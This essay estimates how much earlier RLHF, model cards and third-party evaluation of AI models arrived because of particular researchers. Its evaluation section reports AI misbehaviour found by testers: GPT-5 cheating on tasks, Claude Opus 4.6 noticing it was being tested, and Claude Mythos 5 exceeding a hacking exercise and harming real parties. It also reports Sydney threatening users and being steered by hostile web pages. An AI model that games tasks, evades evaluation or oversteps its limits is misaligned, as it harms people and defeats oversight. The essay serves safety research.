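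The closest thing to a fair test is comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, because OpenAI made both and only the later one used reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. Others in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI may also have changed the training data, in which case part of that gain did not come from RLHF. They also noted that the comparisons used ordinary tasks, whereas a company launching a chatbot worries about the worst thing it will say to someone trying to provoke it. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, which is the main purpose of a safeguard.

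In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took it as a test of doing without RLHF, in which Microsoft had used the next best method for a few months and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

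This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The account of how Microsoft trained Sydney was a guess, and one commenter who accepted it thought the company had done supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither of them used RLHF. Sydney also read web pages as it answered, so people could publish pages designed to steer it, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. "Unviable" also seems too strong, because within two weeks Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, and it kept the product.

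An older and smaller accident shows how easily people can blame a method for a mistake in using it. A commenter replying to Marks in *Sam Marks's Shortform* says a friend trained a customer service model in 2021. The model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment while the friend was demonstrating it to a potential customer. He had trained it to predict the whole conversation instead of only the assistant's side, and a user had once written that comment. Supervised training done properly would not have taught the model to talk like its users.

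A more principled reason to expect imitation to fall short is that a model that imitates a fixed set of good answers never gets corrected on its own mistakes. In RLHF, people judge what the model itself writes. Ziegler and colleagues tested part of this by collecting new judgements during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time to those of a model trained only on judgements collected at the start, though collecting new judgements made no difference on the simpler style tasks. In a related result, Marks, whose group at Anthropic trains models to admit to lies, reports that training for honesty in one setting carried over to others, raising the average honesty rate on five tests from 27% to 52%. But such training works only if the model would otherwise have lied in the training setting.

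But text-davinci-002 had most of this advantage too, because OpenAI trained it on the best-rated answers from its models. So the realistic substitute for RLHF in 2022 was better than FLAN, and probably better than Sydney. I would guess it offered between half and four-fifths of RLHF's benefit as a safeguard, and a larger share of its benefit as a product, but nobody has measured this.

### Were later methods independent?

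By mid-2023 RLHF had become an industry norm. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* described it as "the central method" for tuning the most advanced language models. Developers have since changed their training methods. If the new methods would have appeared without RLHF, they limit how long a good substitute would have taken to arrive.

Marks discusses work at OpenAI in which researchers trained models to report on whether they had followed their instructions. A language model judge scored each report for accuracy, and the researchers mixed this training into the company's standard reinforcement learning. This is recognisably the 2017 loop, in which one model scores answers and another learns to raise its score. The main difference is that the judge works from written instructions, so nobody has to collect thousands of human comparisons first.

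This grew out of RLHF rather than arising independently. It comes from the same companies, and often from people who had worked on RLHF. But it shows that the expensive part of the technique could be replaced once models were good enough to judge answers. Christiano says his team discussed at the time whether a later model might predict what people would prefer without new data. In 2023, a lab that had never heard of RLHF could have asked a strong language model to grade answers and trained on the grades.

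Reasoning models also limit how long training with human feedback could have been delayed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to think through problems before answering, and other labs soon followed. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so this kind of training doesn't need a model of human preferences. Any lab running it could easily have added human ratings. But OpenAI had spent years learning to run reinforcement learning on language models, partly through RLHF, and without that experience o1 might have come later too.

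### A range for each stage

Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind never start their joint RLHF project in 2017, but everyone involved keeps their job and works on something else.

The next candidate for the demonstration was Deep TAMER, presented in September 2017 by a team that included Peter Stone, co-inventor of an older feedback method called TAMER. Deep TAMER learned an Atari bowling game from 15 minutes of human feedback. The feedback was praise and criticism instead of comparisons, and the agent chose each action by predicting what the trainer would approve of next. The lead time is three months if Deep TAMER counts as a substitute, and 27 months if a substitute must use comparisons and full reinforcement learning, which Böhm and colleagues were the next to do. Either way, it looks almost certain that someone would have produced a demonstration within five years.

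For language models, the lead time is zero if the work by Böhm and colleagues counts. If only large, general models count, the next separate team to train one on human ratings was Google's, with LaMDA, 28 months later, though LaMDA did not use reinforcement learning.

The public assistant is harder, because the rival is a team that never had to start. Suppose Schulman's team had begun from nothing when GPT-3 came out in June 2020. Irving's team began in 2018, and from January of that year to ChatGPT took 58 months. If Schulman's team had needed a fraction f of that time, then:

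Delay = 58f − 29 months

The 29 is the number of months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The delay is zero if the work takes half as long (f = 0.5), about 15 months if it takes three-quarters as long, and 29 months if it takes just as long. Half as long is plausible, because Irving's team spent much of its first two years building software for language models that OpenAI was developing anyway, and it had no model of GPT-3's size to work with until 2020. A 29-month delay would also extend past the release of o1, so 22 months is a more sensible maximum.

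| Stage | Actual arrival | Shortest lead time | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2012 or earlier | None | None |
| Demonstration with deep learning | June 2017 | 3 months, if Deep TAMER counts | 27 months, if Böhm and colleagues were the first real substitute |
| Use on a language model | September 2019 | None, if Böhm and colleagues count | 28 months, if the model had to be large and general |
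| Public assistant | November 2022 | None, if Schulman's team works twice as fast or supervised training is just as good | 22 months, if nobody manages it before o1 |
| Industry norm | Mid-2023 | None, for the same reasons | 14 months, if labs add human ratings only after o1 |

The early lead times don't carry over to the later stages, because a good assistant had to wait for a model like GPT-3.

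The figures for the public assistant also ignore what people would have used in the meantime. If supervised training offers a share q of RLHF's benefit, a lead of L months is worth only (1 − q) × L months of the full benefit. With a 15-month lead, that comes to three months if q is four-fifths and seven or eight if q is one half. Since the lead could easily have been zero, about three months seems a fair central guess for the whole project, and I would be surprised by more than a year.

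The figure for Christiano alone must be smaller. Irving was keener on language models than Christiano was, and Amodei, Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback in 2017 when he was considering a simulated version. Without Christiano, Leike would still have been at DeepMind, and Irving and Amodei at OpenAI. The 2017 paper might have come later or looked quite different, but it's hard to see ChatGPT being delayed by more than a month or two.

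### How much it sped up AI

People who debate RLHF often conflate how much sooner it arrived with how much sooner it made powerful AI arrive. Christiano has made what he calls a wild guess about the second. He estimates that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, which brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

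He and Habryka disagree most about ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that it led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He guessed that total investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that successful products explained half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would then need to account for 8–20% of the $50–125 billion, which didn't seem like much to him for the most successful AI product so far. After reading that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

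Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. It amounted to a 2–5% increase, which he thought might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into building very powerful systems, so each dollar would count for perhaps three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had set off a damaging race between Google and Microsoft.

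Habryka and Christiano disagree even more about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no share, but he thinks supervised training would have worked about as well. If RLHF's share were a tenth (my figure), it would account for less than three days.

Christiano also argues that ChatGPT caused a stir because the public had underestimated language models, and he expected GPT-4 to correct that if nothing else did. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought the excitement forward by those 15 weeks, and AI progress ran 10% faster during them, it moved progress forward by a week and a half. To reach Habryka's figure of eight to 16 weeks, progress would have had to run about 50–100% faster, which is hard to believe. His figure therefore depends on effects that GPT-4 would not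 have produced, such as the race. He may be right about those, though GPT-4 could plausibly have started the same race in March.

RLHF's lead time and Habryka's speed-up both depend heavily on how good supervised training was. Anyone who says that RLHF gave the world decent assistants a year early, because nothing else worked, must also accept a good part of the speed-up, and dismissing the speed-up because supervised training would have been good enough means giving up most of the lead time. The only way to credit RLHF with the lead time without blaming it for the speed-up is to argue that supervised assistants would have sold just as well while behaving worse, but Microsoft's experience with Sydney suggests that bad behaviour has a commercial cost.

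## Model cards: how much earlier did they come?

Almost anyone who noticed that AI models lacked proper documentation could have invented the model card, whereas RLHF took years of engineering. Five teams proposed documents of this kind within seven months in 2018. Developers then took years to publish them routinely, and many still leave out the parts about limits and risks. We therefore need separate estimates of how much earlier the idea arrived and how much earlier the practice did.

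### A two-page record for every model

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. They suggested nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The section on intended use would also list uses the model is unsuitable for, much like the warning label on a toy.

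The results section requires the most new work. Developers should report error rates for separate groups of people, and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide bad results for one group. The team wrote a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photos. When the program classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

Their other sample card covered a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and some users noticed. This had improved by version five. Mitchell and colleagues thought that a card for each launch might have helped the developers find the problem sooner.

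"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also warns that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. It says cards are unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon.

### Five proposals, and who knew about whom

The five teams borrowed from different fields. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) drew on electronics, where even a resistor comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) drew on psychology and medicine, where researchers have to describe the people they studied. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) copied the nutrition labels on food packaging. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) adapted the declarations that manufacturers write to show that a product meets a standard.

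| Proposal | First appeared | What it documents | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | 23 March 2018 | Datasets, and also trained models and online AI services | Timnit Gebru led it and later co-wrote model cards |
| Nutrition label | Website by 2 April 2018, paper in May | Datasets | Separate authors, who cite datasheets and data statements |
| Data statements | Submitted May 2018, published December | Language datasets | Separate authors, who cite datasheets and the nutrition label |
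| FactSheets | 22 August 2018 | AI services | Separate authors, who built on the three above |
| Model cards | October 2018 | Trained models | Shares Gebru with datasheets and cites all four |

The teams depended on each other less than their citations suggest. Bender and Friedman cite datasheets, but a footnote shows they had consulted the medical guidelines behind their proposal by July 2017, eight months before the datasheets draft appeared. They also say that at least three other groups were working in parallel. The nutrition label had a website within ten days of the datasheets draft, so its team had almost certainly started work before they could read the draft.

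Three of the five proposals were independent efforts to document data. The other two focus on finished models or services, and both built on earlier work. Arnold and colleagues say that their work builds on the dataset proposals, and Gebru and colleagues later described model cards as follow-up work to datasheets.

Mitchell's and Holland's teams also both mention racial bias in face recognition as a reason for better documentation. Early in 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to a third of the time. Without Gebru, therefore, two proposals would have lost a co-author and some of the evidence that made people want them.

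If only the model card project had not happened, the idea would have arrived no later, because FactSheets came out six weeks before model cards. The revised FactSheets paper also calls for results broken down by age, place or gender. The loss would have been a short format and a catchy name, which may have mattered later.

The answer changes if we suppose that datasheets had never been proposed either. Gebru's team had already suggested that a datasheet for a trained model should describe its training data and tested behaviour, so the idea dates from March. IBM's FactSheets followed five months later. Without datasheets, IBM's team might have needed longer, but it would still have had two other proposals from that spring to build on. A year seems a generous upper limit on how much earlier model cards came.

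### From proposal to habit

In November 2019, Google Cloud introduced model cards for two image-recognition services, and OpenAI published one for its language model GPT-2. Both companies credited the paper. When Google released a free tool for writing model cards in 2020, the cards it had published covered only those two services and some open-source models, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Model Card Toolkit to promote AI model transparency*.

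Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, did more to make cards routine. According to its developer guide, *Model Cards*, the card is the README file, which visitors see first on a model's page. The guide refers developers to Mitchell's paper for what to write about limits and bias. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) then gave the site's users a new template and a tool for filling it in without programming.

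The guidebook's third author is the same Margaret Mitchell, who had moved to Hugging Face. So an investigator who imagines history without the 2018 paper but with Mitchell should expect her to push for something similar there. Imagining history without Mitchell would remove both the proposal and some of the later work that spread it.

The guidebook's list of large models with cards had only five entries, and one of them was the "system card" that OpenAI had published for its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Unlike a model card, a system card covers the whole product, including the filters and access rules around the model. OpenAI published another with GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of that July, Google, Anthropic and Meta had each published a model card with a major language model, so July 2023 is a reasonable date for the norm among large developers.

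System cards have since grown very long. Anthropic's May 2025 card for its Claude 4 models ran to about 120 pages. A safety researcher can learn far more from it than from a two-page card, but a buyer choosing between models probably won't read it.

Amazon began publishing "service cards" in late 2022. *Amazon introduces service cards to enhance responsible AI* cites Google's model cards as background, but a card for a whole service is closer to what IBM had proposed in its FactSheets paper. Amazon could have found nearly everything it needed in that paper, so its cards might have come at about the same time without Mitchell's team.

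Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face all credited the paper, so their adoption dates can't show when they would have acted without it. IBM, the best available comparison, put sample FactSheets online in 2020, roughly a year after Google's first cards.

### What the cards leave out

By August 2025, two-thirds of the models on Hugging Face had a card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The median card had 238 words and the shortest had 11 characters, so counting cards overstates how much documentation there is.

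*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of the site's cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needs. Several other topics that matter for transparency appeared in fewer than half. Over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's decisions.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used a much larger sample of 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of what went into a model. Their completeness averaged 54 out of 100, but the part covering model-card documentation averaged only 19.5%. Software generated these inventories from the site and may have missed limits that a developer explained in ordinary prose, so the figure could be higher for a human reader.

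These gaps matter for lead time because programmers wrote README files long before 2018. Without model cards, people sharing a model would still have described its design and posted its test scores, if only to attract users. The paper added the less flattering parts, such as unsuitable uses and results for separate groups. If developers mostly fill in what a README would have contained anyway, the time gained applies to only a small part of the document.

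Developers have some private reason to write more. Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied model cards on Hugging Face in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024). An earlier version of the study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), reported a moderate effect of cards on downloads. Christiano's argument that useful things attract other builders therefore applies to cards in general, but much less to a section on a model's weaknesses, since an honest one could put users off.

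### When the card comes late

Large developers have more staff to write cards, but in 2025 some of them released major models without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a card about three weeks later. The card was only a few pages long, and critics complained that it included little about safety tests. Google said the card was delayed because the first release had been experimental, although the public could already use the model.

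In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable). Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card on 20 August. Grok 4.1 followed on 17 November, so Grok 4 had no card for 42 of its 131 days as the latest main version, or about a third of that time.

In 2026, the complaint was more often that the documents were hard to compare. In a week when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that most models come with some mix of test results, system cards and technical reports. But companies often run different tests, and even when they report the same one, they may use different versions or settings. Mitchell's team had wanted people to be able to compare models before choosing one, which isn't easy with 120 pages from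 each company.

An investigator who wants one date for "the industry publishes model cards" has to decide how many models need cards, how soon after release, and what the cards must contain. If a simple majority of models on Hugging Face is enough, the practice had arrived by August 2025 at the latest, but it had not if nine in ten need a card. For large developers, July 2023 works if it is enough for most major releases to have cards, but not if every release needs one on the day. If cards must contain comparable results for different groups of people, as the 2018 paper recommended, the norm has still not arrived, and nobody can yet credit the paper with bringing it forward because there is no actual arrival date to compare with.

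The late cards also show that the norm can weaken after it has started. A company can skip a card by calling a release experimental or saying the model isn't at the frontier. If a fifth of major releases come without a card, the norm produces at most four-fifths of its full benefit, however early it started.

### What the laws can date

A legal duty limits how long a voluntary practice could have been delayed, if the law would have passed without the practice. The European Union's AI Act has required documentation for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep a technical file on how they trained and tested the model, give it to regulators on request, and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. They must also publish a summary of the training data, but most of the rest can stay private.

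California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before or when releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Larger developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report is much closer to a public model card, and the law expressly allows developers to publish this information in a model card or system card.

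Because of that provision, SB 53's date is nearly useless as independent evidence of when model cards would have come anyway. Without existing cards to build on, legislators might have had to invent a format and persuade companies to accept it, so the bill could have taken longer or left the duty out.

Better evidence comes from Europe, where the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already required makers of high-risk systems to state each system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. European law had long required similar instructions from makers of medical devices and machinery. IBM's team drew on the same tradition of product documentation, so lawmakers could have written most of these requirements without reading a paper about model cards.

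The duties for general-purpose models came later, when model cards were already common. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) listed the draft duties, which included describing a model's capabilities and limits and testing it on standard benchmarks, and based its own proposed format on model cards. Lawmakers may have copied from the cards, although anyone asked to document a product will probably think of its uses, its limits and how well it works. Because of this overlap, August 2025 is only a rough latest date, and it applies only to documents that regulators and business customers can see.

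In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses. This suggests that the wait without model cards would have been shorter, because ChatGPT had made politicians nervous and they would have wanted some promise of openness anyway. But the wording resembles a model card, so the people who drafted it may have had model cards in mind.

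### A range for each stage

Suppose that the model card project never starts, but its authors keep their jobs and Gebru's team still publishes datasheets.

| Stage | Actual arrival | Shortest lead time | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | October 2018 | None, because FactSheets came first | None, for the same reason |
| First use by a large company | November 2019 | None, if Google publishes datasheets for its models instead | 13 months, if IBM is next, at the end of 2020 |
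| Norm among large developers | July 2023 | None, if the White House promise is enough | 25 months, if companies wait for the European duties |
| Legal duty to publish | January 2026, in California | None, if legislators write the same duty anyway | 12 months, if the duty misses one yearly session |

The shortest figure for first use is plausible because Gebru and colleagues report that Google, Microsoft and IBM began trying out datasheets in their product teams. A company that already documents its data needs little persuading to document its models too.

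If public documents were going to become normal anyway, six months is a fair central guess for how much earlier the norm arrived. The companies would have needed some time after July 2023 to agree on a format, but they had FactSheets and datasheets to copy. It is harder to rule out that they would have sent documents to regulators and published only advertising. A one-in-ten chance that public documents would not have become normal within five years raises the expected lead from six months to 11.4 months.

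Without model cards, a README or a technical report would have provided part of the same benefit during the 11.4 months of lead. If these documents would have been half as useful as the cards developers actually publish, the lead is worth about 5.7 months of the cards' benefit.

The estimate depends most on whether companies would have kept their 2023 promise by publishing test results and limits without an established format to follow. If they would have done so at once, the norm came almost no earlier because of model cards. If they would have waited for the law, it came about two years earlier, and even then the European duties would have left most of the information unpublished.

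## Third-party evaluation: how much earlier did it come?

A company can publish a model card without asking anyone, but an outside tester usually needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and the developer can refuse the next time. Outside evaluation includes three practices that arrived years apart: experts recruited by the developer look for faults in a model, an independent organisation tests a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and outsiders review a safety case, which is a developer's argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptably low.

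### The first clear cases

The idea of third-party evaluation was around before large AI companies acted on it. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face recognition was an outside test of products already on sale. In April 2020 a large group of researchers, several of them from OpenAI, recommended both third-party audits and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. So none of the actors discussed below gets credit for making the idea itself arrive earlier.

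OpenAI involved outside researchers as early as August 2019, when it announced partnerships with four research organisations while still holding back the largest version of GPT-2. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute, studied whether extremists could use the model to write propaganda. These partners were academics with their own research questions. The image generator DALL-E 2 is a clearer case of experts being recruited to attack a model before launch. OpenAI began recruiting them in February 2022 and described their work in the model's system card that April. For GPT-4, it recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity.

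Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, after leaving OpenAI. A small team there under Beth Barnes tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could copy themselves to other computers, get money and avoid being shut down. The team later became METR, an independent non-profit. METR dates its public update on this work to 17 March 2023, three days after both models came out.

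ARC concluded that the GPT-4 it tested could not do this. But according to OpenAI's system card, ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts, fixing one of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier version. The first independent test for dangerous abilities therefore used a weaker model than the one the public got.

Outside review of a safety case came two and a half years later. On 28 October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, whose reviewers had seen an unredacted draft, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day.

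One other review could also be counted as the first. A progress report by METR (2025) links to a review, dated 23 October 2025, of the methods OpenAI had used to test its open-weight gpt-oss models. This review is dated five days earlier, and OpenAI had asked for comments before releasing the models in August. But the reviewers were commenting on how to run a test, whereas Bowman and colleagues were arguing that the risk from a company's deployed models was acceptable, which is a much larger claim for an outsider to check.

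### Who would have tested without ARC

Suppose that ARC's evaluation team never forms and its members do unrelated work. Several other organisations tested unreleased models within the next two years.

| Possible substitute | First relevant test | Months after March 2023 | Link to ARC's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts in chemistry and security | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0 | OpenAI recruited them separately |
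| Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy | Claude, work described in July 2023 | 4 | None known |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 15 | Partner from September 2023 |
| Apollo Research, a non-profit | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 18 | Separate team, though METR tested o1 too |
| US AI Safety Institute | New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 19 | Christiano was its head of AI safety |

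The experts who tested GPT-4 are a stronger rival example of third-party evaluation than they first seem. Before the model's release, one of them, an outside chemist, tested it for a dangerous ability by connecting it to other software and using it to find and order substitutes for a chemical compound. But he had no organisation behind him that could publish its own account and test the next model.

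Gryphon had both the organisation and the expertise. In the first half of 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists, including Gryphon's, testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. But a consultancy works for its client, and Anthropic announced the results itself. ARC's lead time changes by about a year depending on whether Gryphon counts as an independent body.

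Academic auditors had the access they needed but were testing for other things. In November 2022 a Stanford team published a comparison of 30 language models, including a non-public one that Anthropic had let it test. The team measured accuracy, bias, toxic language and several other things, but not whether a model could act on its own. A university group could probably have added such tests within a year if somebody had persuaded it that they mattered, and that kind of persuasion was a large part of ARC's work.

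The British government is the hardest case to judge. It set up a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023, mostly in response to ChatGPT, and would surely have done so without ARC. But the taskforce's first progress report, that September, listed ARC's team among its technical partners. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. In May 2024 the institute published its first results, which covered five unnamed models that were already public. The following month Anthropic said that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, which seems to be the first time a developer confirmed such testing for a named model.

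Losing ARC would have slowed the institute down a little, because ARC had ready-made tests of whether a model could act on its own. But the institute would still have gone ahead, because it had several other partners and its research director, Geoffrey Irving, had run OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. A three-month delay would put its first test in September 2024, when Apollo tested o1.

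The American institute is much less useful as evidence because it was not clearly independent of ARC. ARC's founder was the institute's head of AI safety.

### Access without much scrutiny

An outside test makes people safer only if the tester would notice a serious problem and somebody would act on it. Developers have given testers access much faster than testers have learned to use it.

Third-party evaluation has made real progress since ARC's tests of GPT-4. By August 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR's testers could have an AI system search GPT-5's written reasoning before release. The search helped them judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and showed that it had cheated on many tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and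 OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

But models have since become harder to test. Apollo had access to Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026, and found that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies in the time available and gave no formal assessment, though this still formally counts as a pre-release test by an independent body.

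METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the same model in March. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Part of the evidence for the model's safety therefore came from its release, and a review that depends on such evidence can't replace a test before release.

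The pattern was the same in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

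That last doubt matters most for credit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A reviewer passes 95% of safe models but also 70% of dangerous ones (the numbers are invented). After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 7.6%

If the reviewer passed only 10% of dangerous models, the figure would fall to 1.2%. The weaker reviewer catches 30% of dangerous models and the better one catches 90%. So even if the developer acts on every warning, a year of the weaker reviews does only as much good as four months of the better ones.

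Limited access explains part of the weakness. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Its trust, which elects most of the board, can request outside reviews of risk reports but had not done so by August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

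Better terms came that same month, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. This came 43 months after ARC's first published tests.

Two METR reviews of the same topic allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. In November, it reviewed a later version with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they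 had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This finding is more specific and more useful than the one in May. The models had improved between the two reviews, so the extra access may not fully explain the difference.

The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions conflict with the standard Cotra (2026) had set out a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outsiders should mainly produce and publish new evidence. Without it, nobody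 can tell whether an evaluator is demanding or friendly.

Outside testers sometimes find something important. In 2026 the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published what had happened and no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. The institute learned something that a safer test might have missed, but any account of the benefit has to subtract the harm to the people affected.

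### When the developer can take access back

A lead time accurately measures the benefit only if the safeguard stays in use, and developers may end voluntary access. Suppose a tester starts work in January, the developer ends the arrangement in May, and a different tester would have started 15 months after the first one anyway. The early start then adds four months of testing, not 15. The gain could be negative if the first tester did the work so badly that the developer then turned the second one away.

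ARC's early work shows how large the correction can be. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the 15-month gap in the table. In that time OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made about 11 major releases: GPT-4, Claude, PaLM 2, Claude 2, Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. If ARC's only tests before release were the two it announced in March 2023, the gain is:

15 × 2 ÷ 11 = 2.7 months of full coverage

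This count is harsh on ARC, because some releases matter more than others. No rival clearly beat GPT-4 for about a year, so for 12 of the 15 months the most capable public model was one that ARC had tested in some form. The two ways of counting give a range of about three to 12 months. ARC's successor, METR, didn't claim much for this period. In 2024 it described its earlier work with the companies as informal pilots and said that it had no formal commitments about access.

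In the public record, cases of shorter or later testing are easier to find than cases of access being withdrawn completely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week-long test would have missed those, but it would still appear as a pre-release test in a list of dates. METR had about three weeks with o3 that spring. Google gave the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public could use it.

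Companies have also weakened promises that outside reviewers might have held them to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who says the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. An outside reviewer can still call the evidence inadequate, but the policy no longer commits Anthropic to stop if it is.

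Some critics think this makes the arrangement ineffective. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority there that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such ties.

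Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the October terms, which answer part of the complaint. A reviewer who can publish an unwelcome conclusion has some power even without authority, and METR has since used that power to say that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold. The point about revoking access still holds, because Anthropic could end the arrangement next year, with some damage to its reputation, and the time gained would then stop growing.

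### What the law requires

A legal duty would make access harder to withdraw. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but lets them do the testing themselves. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models too, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. But a company that has signed uses the code to show that it complies with the Act, so it can't stop outside testing without explaining itself to a regulator.

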